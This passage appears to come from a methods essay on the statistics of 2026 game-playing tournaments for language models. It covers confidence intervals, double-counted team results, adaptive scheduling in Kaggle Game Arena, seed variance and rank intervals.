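Four other arenas of 2026 use a limited number of games in different ways. In *Age of LLM*, two models each try to destroy the other's base on a small map. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ten strategy board games. Its entrants are combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its context. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) has 22 games of bargaining, bluffing and hidden roles. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), models write programs that play the computer game StarCraft.

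| Arena | Entrants | Games played | Independent unit | Units per entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Age of LLM* | 15 | 54 | Match | 3 to 15 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 | 480 | Match | 120 |
| He and colleagues | 10 | 4,588 | Episode (one complete game) | 1,228 |
| McPheeters | 9 | 10,530 | Run in which a model writes a program | 5 |

*Age of LLM* has 105 possible pairings but only 54 matches, so at least 51 pairs never met. Each match uses a new map, and the models keep no memory of earlier matches, so matches can reasonably be treated as independent. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches. A bootstrap interval for a perfect record would have zero width, so the paper uses an exact binomial interval for the win rate, which runs from 59% to 100%. Grok 4.3 lost all four of its matches, and the same method gives an interval from 0% to 60%.

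In the middle of the table, the bootstrap intervals overlap almost entirely. Gemini Flash 3.5, in second place, has an interval of 1.50 to 3.00 points per match, and GLM 5.2, tied for seventh, has 0.50 to 2.67. The Bradley–Terry order is almost identical to the order by points, but *Age of LLM* warns that two methods applied to the same sparse results would agree almost automatically. The paper does not claim to have found a stable order among the models.

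The first player won 24 of 53 decided matches, with a Wilson interval of 33% to 59%. That range leaves room for a sizeable advantage for either player, although the paper concludes that moving first gives no advantage. For a stable ranking, the paper recommends at least 20 matches per pairing with the sides swapped, which would take 2,100 matches and cost about $3,600 at the published prices. Even then, the favourite in a given pairing would be detectable only if it won about 80% of the time.

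The strongest claim the matches support is about the game, in which models that race to build a nuclear weapon usually win. Such models won 28 of the 36 matches played under the later rules, with a Wilson interval of 62% to 88%.

### Seats and shared results

In a two-player game, an organiser can cancel the advantage of a seat by having the players swap sides. Three players can sit in six different orders, and twelve entrants form 220 groups of three, so playing every group in every order would take 1,320 matches per board game. Zhang and colleagues played 48 matches per game and used a weaker balance, in which each entrant plays 12 matches, four in each seat.

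This cancels the average advantage of a seat but doesn't fully balance the opponents. An entrant has 24 opponent meetings in 12 appearances, so it meets each of the other eleven only about twice. The schedule also doesn't balance who plays directly after whom, which matters in Azul, a tile-drafting game where one player's choice can leave the next with tiles that lose them points.

Zhang and colleagues score an entrant by the share of opponents it finishes above. The three pairwise results of a match are not independent, because if A finishes above B and B above C, A must finish above C. If the three players are equally strong, each scores 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, so the variance of a player's score is 1/6. It would be 1/8 if the player's two comparisons were independent, so resampling pairs would underestimate the variance by a quarter. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by resampling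 whole matches.

GPT-5.6-Sol took the top two places, with 75.6% in the OpenCode harness and 75.4% in Codex. The 0.2-point difference has an interval of −8.6 to 9.3. Qwen3.8-Max in the Qwen Code harness came third with 70.2%, and its interval overlaps those of both GPT-5.6-Sol entrants. The strongest claim the ranking supports is that the intervals for both GPT-5.6-Sol entrants lie entirely above those of the other nine entrants.

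One board game is not enough for a reliable ranking. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly split each game's 48 matches into two random halves and compared the rankings. The average Kendall correlation was 0.47, so the halves agreed on the order of roughly 73% of pairs, ignoring ties. Splendor had the lowest correlation, 0.18, and Ark Nova the highest, 0.69. A ranking averaged over nine games correctly ordered 84% of pairs in the tenth. The 73% and 84% aren't directly comparable, because nine games supply 432 matches and half of one game only 24, but they show that the overall ranking is much more dependable than any single game's.

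For this reason, the claims about particular types of game should be treated cautiously. In four games with spatial planning and no hidden information, Qwen3.8-Max did better in Qwen Code than in OpenCode by an average of 29.7 points. In the other six games, the average difference was zero. The interval for this contrast is 11.9 to 46.9. But Zhang and colleagues appear to have chosen the grouping after seeing where the model did well, so new matches would be a fairer test.

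Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that replayed the same starting positions against the same opponents, changing only the model or harness. In Splendor, Qwen3.8-Max scored 33% in OpenCode and 92% in Qwen Code, and it did better in Qwen Code from all six starting positions. Each position is one independent unit, so the sample size is six. If the harness made no difference, the probability of all six favoring the same harness would be 1/32, or about 3%. Correcting for the experiment's four comparisons raises this two-sided p-value to 12.5%, and they treat the result as a reason to repeat the test.

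### One result counted eight times

SocialGym balances opponents more thoroughly. In games for two players or two teams, every model meets every other model equally often and plays both sides. In the team games, one model controls a whole team. In Werewolves, for example, one model controls the two werewolves and another controls the four villagers.

SocialGym's ratings, however, count one team's victory as many results, because they record an outcome for every pair of opposing players. A victory in Werewolves, where two players face four, counts as eight wins. Across the six hidden-role games, a model's 324 episodes become 1,782 outcomes, almost half of the roughly 3,700 behind its overall rating. SocialGym computes its confidence intervals by resampling these outcomes rather than whole episodes, and reports that the intervals separate 38 of the 45 pairs of models.

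The intervals are too narrow, because eight copies of a result contain no more information than one. The number of copies per episode in the six games is 3, 4, 4, 6, 8 and 8. Counting a result k times multiplies its contribution to the variance by k², but the bootstrap assumes k. The true variance is therefore larger by a factor of

(3² + 4² + 4² + 6² + 8² + 8²)/(3 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 8) = 205/33 = 6.2

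and the hidden-role intervals should be about √6.2 = 2.5 times as wide. By a similar calculation for all the competitive games, the overall intervals should be about twice as wide, so fewer than 38 pairs may really be separate.

Even after this correction, the four models with 4 billion parameters or fewer remain clearly below the other six in the hidden-role games. GPT-5-mini also has the highest rating in all five families of games. These are the best-supported claims about the models, and they are broader than any claim about neighbouring ranks.

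As another check, splitting the data in half gives reliabilities of 0.89 to 0.94 for the hidden-role, bluffing and matrix games, where 1 means perfect agreement between the halves. Reliability is lower for the economic games (0.68) and the social strategy games (0.55). Only two competitive games represent each of these last two families.

A separate experiment added an opponent that makes random legal moves. Every model was rated higher overall than this player, but the typical lead varied from 205 Elo points in the hidden-role games to 10 in the matrix games. In the matrix games, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-3B were rated clearly below the random player, and Qwen3-1.7B slightly below. Part of the reason is that no strategy beats random play on average in rock-paper-scissors. A model's lead over one fixed opponent therefore depends strongly on the game, but the experiment doesn't show how the order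 of the ten models would change if their usual opponents were different.

Some games also involve a lot of luck. He et al. ran 90 pairs of games of Survivor, in which six players vote each other out. Both games in a pair had the same models in the same seats and the same starting conditions, but the winner changed in 73% of pairs. If the winner were drawn at random from the six players, it would change 83% of the time, so one game of Survivor gives little information about which model plays best.

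### Five programs per model

In StarSkirmish, each model has one hour to write a program, or bot, in C++. The bot then plays 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents: ten competitive bots written by people and three simple demonstration bots. McPheeters repeats the whole process five times per model and averages the five win rates. In an earlier version, the models' bots played one another for Elo ratings, but with fixed opponents a new model can enter without changing the other models' scores.

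A model's five bots play 1,170 games in total. If those games were independent, a score near 38% would have a 95% interval of about ±3 points. But each bot comes from a single hour of programming, and a bad design decision affects all 234 of its games, so the independent unit is the run that produced the bot.

Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst runs were 18 points apart. With five runs, that range suggests a standard deviation of about 8 points between runs and an interval of about ±10 points for the average. The ranges for GPT-6 Astra (9 points) and Claude Opus 5.5 (8 points) were much smaller. Luck in the games alone could produce a range of up to about 7 points at a 38% win rate, so these two models' runs may have differed very little in quality.

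Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 came third to fifth with scores between 37 and 39, and McPheeters rightly describes them as functionally tied. Playing more games with the same bots would hardly help to separate them, so McPheeters would need more runs.

The best-supported result is the gap between the AI-written bots and the strongest human-written ones. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but its five bots won only 7% of their games against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. Different seeds would be very unlikely to close a gap that large, though the one-hour limit may explain part of it.

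Another problem with fixed opponents is that the models can practise against the same 13 bots that later determine their scores. McPheeters found that the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. This practice probably taught the models to write better bots in general, but it may also have taught them to beat these particular opponents, as happened with the computer-trained strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Games against bots that no model had practised against would help separate these effects.

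## Kaggle Game Arena: a large tournament with a changing pool

Google DeepMind and Kaggle opened Game Arena in August 2025 with an exhibition chess knockout between eight language models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced that the ranking would instead come from a round robin with more than a hundred matches between every pair of models.

By early 2026 the arena also had poker and the hidden-role game Werewolf. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes full round robins with 40 chess games or 20,000 mirrored poker hands per pairing. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker. GPT-5.2 was clearly first in poker after 180,000 hands per model, winning an average of 47 big blinds per 100 hands (95% interval 40 to 54).

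One weak entrant had a large effect on the poker ranking. GPT-5 mini accounted for 68% of the four losing models' combined net losses. Grok 4 won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents, but finished third on chips because it won by large margins against opponents it matched up well against. It beat GPT-5 mini in 90% of their matches. GPT-5 mini finished last, but beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 65% of their matches.

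Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also listed problems for future work. A fixed number of games per pairing wastes money on lopsided pairs, models keep being added and retired, and the arena had no rating that combined different games. Plomecka and colleagues' leaderboard, reported in November 2026, addresses all of these. It covers 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which played 147,015 episodes across ten different games. An episode is one complete game, or 100 hands in poker. The first release had 23 models and 64,251 episodes.

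### From episodes to one rating

Five of the ten games are board games without hidden information: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. Poker, Dark Hex, and a bargaining game hide information from the players. In the two team games, Word Association and Coin Game, one model plays both members of a team.

Where seats or roles can matter, the organisers use mirrored play, as in duplicate poker. If only one episode of a mirrored pair is scheduled, the software continues to request the other, even if the pairing already looks settled.

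Each episode then becomes a win, a draw or a loss. A poker session won by one chip therefore counts as much as a rout, so a model like Grok 4, which won big but not often, would rank lower under this rule than on chips. A single Bradley–Terry model is fitted to all ten games by finding the strengths that maximise

Σ_g (1/N_g) Σ_m [ s_m log p_m + (1 − s_m) log(1 − p_m) ]

Here N_g is the number of episodes of game g, s_m is the first model's result in episode m (1, 1/2 or 0), and p_m is the model's predicted chance of winning. Dividing by N_g gives every game the same total weight. Without this division, poker's 29,932 episodes would count more than three times as much as chess's 8,838.

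Poker has a tenth of the weight and made up 20.4% of the episodes, but it accounted for 72.5% of the $1.44 million that the games cost, because 100 hands take about 258 model calls per side. The poker data ends on 8 October and includes only 28 models. The 11 models without poker results include the top three on the leaderboard.

### Spending episodes on close pairs

A scheduler decides which pairs play next, separately within each game. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results so far and calculates its confidence in the order of each pair:

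q = Φ(|d| / √V)

In this formula, d is the difference between the two fitted strengths, V is the estimated variance of that difference, and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. A pair with no results has q = 0.5. The scheduler keeps a fraction 1 − x³ of the planned episodes, where x = 20(q − 0.95), restricted to the range 0 to 1.

For example, a lead of about two standard errors gives q = 0.98. Then x = 20 × 0.03 = 0.6, and the fraction is 1 − 0.216 = 0.784, so the scheduler keeps 78 of 100 planned episodes. If the pair has already played 60, it schedules 18 more. At q = 0.99 it keeps 48, and at 0.95 or below it keeps all 100. On the live leaderboard, pairs within 40 Elo points played 95.6% of their full allotment, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%.

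In total the models played 61.7% fewer episodes than the 384,200 that full allotments would have required. This saving is somewhat too high because the scheduler counted each team episode as four results, one for every pair of opposing players, and so stopped too early in the two team games. In the other eight games, the saving was 61.9%. If every scheduled pair had played its full allotment in the team games, the overall saving would have been 53.3%, so a scheduler without this error would have saved between 53.3% and 61.7%.

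The percentage saved also depends on the full allotment, and a larger allotment would have made the saving look larger. The full allotment is 100 episodes per seating order in poker, 40 in Four in a Row and bargaining, and 20 in the other games. Plomecka and colleagues describe these numbers as operational settings, not statistically derived sample sizes.

Stopping early can also produce false winners, as it did in the simulated poker matches where an analyst checked an ordinary interval after every hand. The scheduler reduces this risk by cutting the allotment gradually and using both models' results against everyone else. In simulated tournaments with known strengths, it misordered only 0.13% of the pairs with q above 0.95. With 50 models, it ordered 97.7% of all pairs correctly, compared with 98.6% for a full round robin with four times as many episodes. But these simulations assume that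 the Bradley–Terry model is true, which is the case most favourable to the scheduler.

A replay of real chess games is a better test. Plomecka and colleagues let the scheduler request recorded games from an earlier round robin of 18 models and 6,120 games, one mirrored round at a time. They ran the replay 200 times, shuffling the order of each pair's rounds. The scheduler stopped after 1,462 games on average, and they compared its ranking with one based on the same number of games spread evenly.

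| Compared with the full round robin | Scheduler | Same number of games, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Pairs within 40 Elo points in the same order | 75.2% | 61.1% |
| Same top five | 100% | 54.5% |
| Runner-up comes first instead | 77.5% | 47.0% |
| Typical error in a rating, in Elo points | 36.2 | 34.1 |

The scheduler is clearly better at ordering close pairs and finding the top five, but not at estimating ratings or finding the winner. The full round robin separated its top two models by only 6.7 points, with an interval from −62 to +67, so either could be the better player. Even so, the scheduler put the runner-up first much more often than an even spread did. This may be because the runner-up did relatively well against strong opponents, which the scheduler uses more.

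This kind of scheduler changes the weights w_j in the score formula because a model meets close rivals more often than weak or very strong opponents. Suppose a model leads an opponent by 600 Elo points in one game, where it should win 97% of episodes, and is level with it in another, where it should win 50%. If they play equally many episodes of each game, the model wins 73% overall, which corresponds to a lead of 177 points. If they play 2 episodes of the first game and 40 of the second, it wins 52%, which corresponds to a lead of about 16 points.

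The same effect appeared when Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each of the 39 models and entering it again. The top three were rated 61 to 71 points lower after re-entry, four to five times the width of a typical confidence interval. This happened because the simulated scheduler usually stopped a very lopsided matchup after 2 episodes, whereas the live one had played an average of 6.9. The live leaderboard presumably has a milder version of this distortion, and more episodes under the same schedule wouldn't remove it.

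The scheduler also can't move money between games. Lanctot and colleagues' algorithms choose the task as well, and when tasks ranked the agents very differently, choosing them through proportional representation reduced errors faster. A scheduler that compared games this way might spend less on poker.

### How precise the ratings are

| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | 416.2 to 431.6 |
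| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 354.3 to 368.1 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 | 348.6 to 363.5 |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 | 306.1 to 320.8 |
| 5 | GPT-5.5 | 283.6 | 276.5 to 290.1 |
| 6 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 278.4 | 271.6 to 285.2 |

Plomecka and colleagues computed intervals from 500 bootstrap resamples. When they resampled whole mirrored groups, the intervals averaged 13.8 points wide, and 693 of the 741 pairs of models were distinguishable. These results are far more precise than those from any of the small arenas, such as *Age of LLM*, which couldn't reliably order most of its 15 models.

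Neighbours in the ranking are still hard to tell apart. The difference between two neighbours' ratings has an interval of about ±10 points, but the average gap is only 9, since the 39 models span 346 points. Only 11 of the 38 neighbouring pairs are distinguishable. The models ranked 14th to 24th have ratings from 211 down to 177, and many of their intervals overlap. If the 5-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol is real, confirming it would take about 3.5 times as many episodes.

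The resampling unit matters because the same luck affects both halves of a mirrored pair. If the player with the better cards always wins in 20 mirrored pairs of poker sessions, each pair ends 1–1. Resampling whole pairs then always gives a win rate of exactly 50%, correctly reflecting that the luck cancels. Resampling the 40 sessions one at a time ignores this and gives a standard error of 8 percentage points. In the arena's data, keeping the pairs together narrowed the intervals by 10% in poker and 12% in bargaining. Resampling sessions separately can also make the interval too narrow if one trick wins from both seats, because the two results then tend to agree.

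Counting each team episode as four independent results cuts the average width from 13.8 to 12.65 points. The two team games supply about a fifth of the variance, and counting each of their results four times reduces their contribution to a quarter of its proper size. This lowers the total variance by about 15% and the width by about 8%. SocialGym made the same mistake with much worse consequences, because team games supplied almost half of its outcomes.

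Using four results per episode affects the scheduler more than it affects the published intervals. In simulated runs of Word Association, 1.68% of confidently ordered pairs were in the wrong order with four results per episode, compared with 0.26% with one. Plomecka and colleagues use one result per episode for the leaderboard, so its intervals don't have this error.

### One number for ten games

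Gemini 4 Carbon leads the overall table but ranks last of 39 in Dots and Boxes. Its overall rating implies that it should beat Claude Fable 5.2 in about 60% of episodes, but the Dots and Boxes ratings imply that Fable should win more than 99% of episodes in that game.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are another example. Their overall ratings in the first release were almost the same, 247.0 and 243.3, but their head-to-head results varied widely by game. In checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, Opus 5 won 54 of their episodes and lost 13, with one draw. Sol won all eight chess games, the poker sessions 118–82, and bargaining 8–2 with 12 draws. The bargaining score could be luck, but Sol also has the higher bargaining rating against the whole pool, 218 to 152, and the intervals don't overlap. Sol is therefore the better choice of the two for negotiation, which the overall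 ratings don't show.

Board games without hidden information get half of the total weight because the suite has five of them. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the results.

| Rule | Pairs that change order, out of 741 | Largest change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every pair of models | 22 | 4 |
| Equal weight for every category of game | 30 | 4 |
| Average of predicted win rates in each game | 22 | 3 |
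| Average of actual win rates in each game | 31 | 4 |
| Average of ranks in each game | 23 | 4 |
| All episodes pooled without weights | 20 | 5 |

These rules give similar orders. The top four stay the same under all of them except equal weight for categories, which moves GPT-5.5 up to fourth and GPT-6 Astra down to fifth. Dropping any one game also leaves the top four unchanged. This is good evidence that the leaders' places don't depend on a particular formula, but it doesn't show whether the same models would lead with ten other games.

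The choice of games deserves attention because Google is an organiser and also made eight of the 39 models, including the top two. In February, when its Gemini models led in chess and Werewolf, Google described the arena as independent. There is no sign that anyone chose the games to favour Google's models, and Gemini 4 Carbon's result in Dots and Boxes is evidence against it. An outside organiser could check by rating the same models on a new set of games.

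### Why GPT-5.5 lost 27 points

GPT-5.5 led the first release with a rating of 310.6. By November its rating had fallen to 283.6 and it was in fifth place, though neither the model nor its harness had changed. The two rating intervals, 302 to 319 and 277 to 290, don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The anchoring of the scale isn't the cause either. Only differences between Elo ratings matter, so an organiser has to choose the zero point. In the first release, the weakest model had a rating of 0. For the second, Plomecka and colleagues chose the zero so that the 15 unchanged models kept the same average rating, 165.49. Had they set the weakest model to 0 again, GPT-5.5 would have dropped to 205.8, an apparent fall of 105 points. Their method avoids 78 points of that fall, and the remaining 27 are a real decline relative to the average of the unchanged models.

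The 15 ratings also moved closer together overall, and their standard deviation fell by 13%. Shrinking every rating towards the mean by that amount would lower GPT-5.5 by 18 points, so this general narrowing accounts for about two thirds of its decline.

Between the releases, sixteen new models entered and eight old ones received an improved harness, which raised their ratings by between 21 and 101 points. The second release also leaves out 35,684 episodes from the first, nearly all involving the old versions of those eight models, so GPT-5.5 lost any easy wins it had among them. Plomecka and colleagues don't separate the effects of the new models and the new harness, so the 27 points can't be divided between the two. Refitting the ratings with only one of these changes would give an estimate. The estimate might depend on which change is applied first, so an analyst should try both orders.

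If one strength per model described the results, neither change should have moved GPT-5.5 relative to the other unchanged models, except by chance. The decline is therefore evidence of opponent dependence, though the schedule may also have contributed. The unchanged models played 2,081 further episodes against one another, and the results were closer to even than the first release predicted. This isn't surprising, since the scheduler adds episodes only for pairs that still look undecided.

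The rating gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also grew, from 3.7 points in the first release to 26.4 in the second, although neither model changed. Part of the reason may be that Opus 5 no longer has a rating in Word Association, where it had lost three of its four episodes against Sol.

Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings depend on the pool, the games, the episodes played and the rules for excluding episodes. They also list the assumption that "one transitive latent strength can summarize performance across games" as a limitation. This assumption can fail even within one game. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the Bradley–Terry model poorly fitted the results of about 200 chess programs.

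Some apparent departures from a single order are sampling noise, however. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles among eight models in 31,472 games of Werewolf, but random samples of 1,000 games from the same data contained two cycles on average. A cycle in an arena with few games may therefore disappear as more are played.

### Sixteen newcomers from the same four companies

The ranks were stable, which supports the leaderboard if ranks matter more than points. Among the 15 unchanged models, only two of 105 pairs changed order when the pool grew from 23 models to 39. GPT-5.6 Sol fell behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Grok 4.5 fell behind o3. No model moved more than one place within this group.

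With the eight upgraded models included, 34 of 253 pairs changed order and one model moved eight places. This is mostly a different effect, because a model with a new harness is a new entrant. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 101 points without any change to the model itself, which is more than the 63-point gap between first and second place.

The stability of the 15 models is good evidence that their order will hold as similar models join. All 16 newcomers were language models from the same four companies. OpenAI made 14 of the 39 models, and the leaderboard doesn't use one of the clone-resistant ratings. If related models share strengths and weaknesses, a company that enters many of them gives those traits more weight in the rankings.

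An entrant doesn't have to be strong to change the order. A chess engine that beat all 39 models would hardly affect it, because every model would lose the same number of points. An entrant that beat some strong models and lost to weaker ones could change the order much more, as James Graaskamp's program did in Axelrod's first tournament. GPT-5 mini came close to this in the earlier poker round robin. One entrant among 39 has limited influence on an average, but several similar ones could have a lot. Removing all of one company's models and refitting the ratings of the rest would be a harder test than the arrival of 16 similar models, and anyone with the episode records could run it.

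## What a tournament report should state

Readers can check a ranking like Game Arena's only if the organiser publishes the records behind it. Researchers have already developed reporting standards for training runs in reinforcement learning and for fixed tests of language models. These standards deal thoroughly with chance but not with opponents, because the agents in those experiments face fixed tasks.

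### Standards from related fields

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, and a different random seed can produce a very different agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). A valid test would give a p-value this small by chance about once in 600 comparisons, so either the split was unusual or the test understated how much the runs vary. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

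In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran each of five algorithms 100 times on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. By resampling these runs, they found that a reliable comparison of median scores needs about 50 to 100 runs. Most published results on the benchmark compared medians from three or five. The published order of two algorithms, DER and OTR, may have been backwards. The scoring rule also affected comparisons. The paper on a third algorithm, CURL, reported the highest score reached during training, and DER scored far above CURL's published result when scored the same way.

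Miller gave similar advice for language model tests in 2024, including the clustered standard errors that tripled the uncertainty on DROP. He also recommends comparing two models question by question, since the same questions tend to be hard for both. In his worked example, this cuts the variance of the difference in their scores by a third. The equivalent in a tournament is to give two entrants the same random seeds and opponents. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the score less certain.

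In simulations of small tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are also too narrow, and that clustered standard errors don't fix the problem when there is little data. According to a checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), conference authors should state which sources of variation their error bars capture and how they calculated the bars.

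### Five sources of variation

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the most thorough measurement of how much an agent's score varies between runs. It tested three models with two sets of tools at two temperature settings, running each of the 12 combinations ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of a combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a gain of 2 or 3 points in a single run may be luck. Scores still varied at temperature 0, as the Thinking Machines test would suggest.

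*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a significance test on one run of each agent can show that the two runs differed, but not that the two agents would differ again. More generally, a tournament has at least five sources of variation, and an interval covers only those that changed during the experiment.

| Source | What varies | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Game seed | Cards, maps and starting positions | Play new seeds, each from both sides |
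| Model sampling | A model's choices in the same situation | Repeat games on one seed |
| Training or bot-writing run | The agent or program that comes out | Start whole new runs |
| Prompt and tools | Instructions, harness and settings | Try several reasonable versions |
| Entrant pool | Which opponents count, and how much | Remove, reweight and add opponents |

*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) separates two of these sources. Its agents write programs that play games, and each cell of the payoff table averages repeated matches between the same two programs. A separate experiment repeated the programming four times and recorded how each agent's rank changed. For four of the six basic agents in Gomoku (five in a row), the standard deviation of the first-round rank was between 1.5 and 1.9 places; random ranks would typically give about 1.5. The chess ranks were steadier, but the Gomoku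 results cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that the ranking is stable. Four repetitions give only a rough estimate of the variation from reprogramming, but replaying matches between the same programs wouldn't have revealed it.

### A thousand games from five runs

Suppose an agent writes a program in each of R separate runs, and each program plays m games. The variance of the agent's average score is

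Var(average) = σ²_run / R + σ²_game / (R × m)

where σ²_run is the variance of the programs' true win rates and σ²_game is the variance of a single game's result for a given program. Playing more games per program shrinks only the second term.

For example, suppose the programs' true win rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then σ²_run = 0.1² = 0.01 and σ²_game = 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24.

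| Runs | Games per run | Total games | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.1 |

With five runs, the standard error can't fall below √(0.01/5) = 4.5 points, however many games the programs play. Treating the 1,000 games as independent would give a standard error of 1.6 points. The 95% interval should be about ±13 points instead of ±3, partly because five runs give a poor estimate of the variance between runs.

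Another way to express this is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between runs, which is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04 in the example. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.04 ≈ 9, so the 1,000 games carry about as much information as 112 independent ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked this kind of calculation on school maths problems built from templates, each with many variants. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu used pilot data from other questions to predict a 3.49-fold increase in the standard deviation, and the actual increase was 3.52-fold.

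A tournament with only one run per agent can't estimate the variance between runs from its own data, but the organiser could borrow an estimate from an earlier, similar tournament. Qiu borrowed an estimate in a similar way in a second test, where all 40 programming tasks came from a single code repository. A bootstrap that resampled repositories had only one to draw from, and its intervals never contained the true score. Ordinary intervals contained it about 95% of the time once they were widened using an estimate of ρ from other agents' results.

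In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight models wrote competing programs and revised them between rounds, in 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each. Rounds in the same tournament are related because each model keeps building on its own earlier code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those straight after a loss, partly because it lost mostly to strong opponents. Because rounds are related, *CodeClash* sensibly calculates win rates from the 1,680 tournaments, not the 25,200 rounds.

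The formula extends to more levels. If the organiser tries P prompts with R runs of each, then

Var(average) = σ²_prompt / P + σ²_run / (P × R) + σ²_game / (P × R × m)

and with a single prompt the first term stays at its full size. Opponents add a similar term, σ²_opponent / K for K opponents, if they resemble a random sample.

### Why fixing the seed isn't enough

Fixing the random seed makes a tournament's result repeatable, so other people can check it, but repeating the result doesn't show whether the winner was lucky. In the rebuilt version of Axelrod's first tournament, three seeds gave three different winners, so running it with only one of those seeds would not show which program is best. A report should therefore list the seeds and give results for many of them.

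*Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that choosing which seeds to report can become a hidden form of multiple testing. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the median standard deviation of an agent's score between runs was 1.5 points. With that much variation, reporting the best of ten runs would overstate the agent's score by an average of 2.3 points, which is about the size of many reported improvements. An organiser can avoid this by choosing the seeds in advance and reporting all of them.

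### Testing every pair

If ten entrants are equally good and an analyst tests each of the 45 pairs on its own games at the 5% level, an average of 2.25 pairs will appear to differ by chance. The probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 90%. If the analyst compares the entrants' overall averages instead, the probability is about 63%, because the tests share data.

Holm's method limits the probability of any false finding to 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Using 0.05/45 instead of 0.05 roughly doubles the number of games needed to confirm the clearest difference. If the organiser names a single pair in advance, that comparison needs no correction.

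Correcting for multiple comparisons can greatly change the conclusions. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined the 45 pairs among the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 programming tasks. With a separate 95% interval for each pair and a minimum lead of 2 points, only five of the orderings were stable, and none were stable when the intervals were widened to hold for all 45 pairs at once.

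The same tests give an interval for each entrant's rank. An entrant's best possible rank is one more than the number of entrants shown to be better, and its worst possible rank is the total number of entrants minus the number shown to be worse. The intervals can be set so that each one contains the true rank 95% of the time, or so that all of them do at once 95% of the time. A published leaderboard should use the joint guarantee, since readers look at every line. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses such intervals to sort models into those certainly in the top K, those certainly outside it, and those unresolved.

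Rank intervals, just like score intervals, depend on which unit is treated as independent. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on questions from 57 subjects, asking each question with 100 different prompts. When they treated every answer as independent, the models were clearly separated. When they treated each subject as one unit, to learn how the models would do on new subjects, the rank intervals of three models all included fourth place.

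### The removal and reweighting tests

In this invented tournament, four entrants play 100 independent games per pairing. Each cell shows how often the entrant in that row wins.

| Entrant | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average | Average without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 45% | 55% | 90% | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| B | 55% | – | 60% | 65% | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| C | 45% | 40% | – | 75% | 53.3% | 42.5% |
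| D | 10% | 35% | 25% | – | 23.3% | – |

The removal test recalculates the averages with each entrant's row and column left out in turn. A stays first when B or C is removed, but when D is removed, B leads A by 7.5 points. D is therefore a kingmaker, as Graaskamp's program was in Axelrod's first tournament.

The reweighting test asks how much the mix of opponents would have to change before the winner did. To compare A and B against the same opponents, count games against oneself as 50%. A then does 5 points worse than B against each of A, B and C, and 25 points better against D. If D makes up a share w of the opponents, A's lead is

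25w − 5(1 − w) = 30w − 5

which is positive only if w is above 1/6. With equal weights w is 1/4, so moving 8.3 percentage points of weight from D to the others removes A's lead. Huang calls the smallest change of this kind the sign-flip radius. It counts both the weight removed and the weight added, so here it's 0.167. A buyer who expects more than one opponent in six to resemble D should choose A, and other buyers should choose B.

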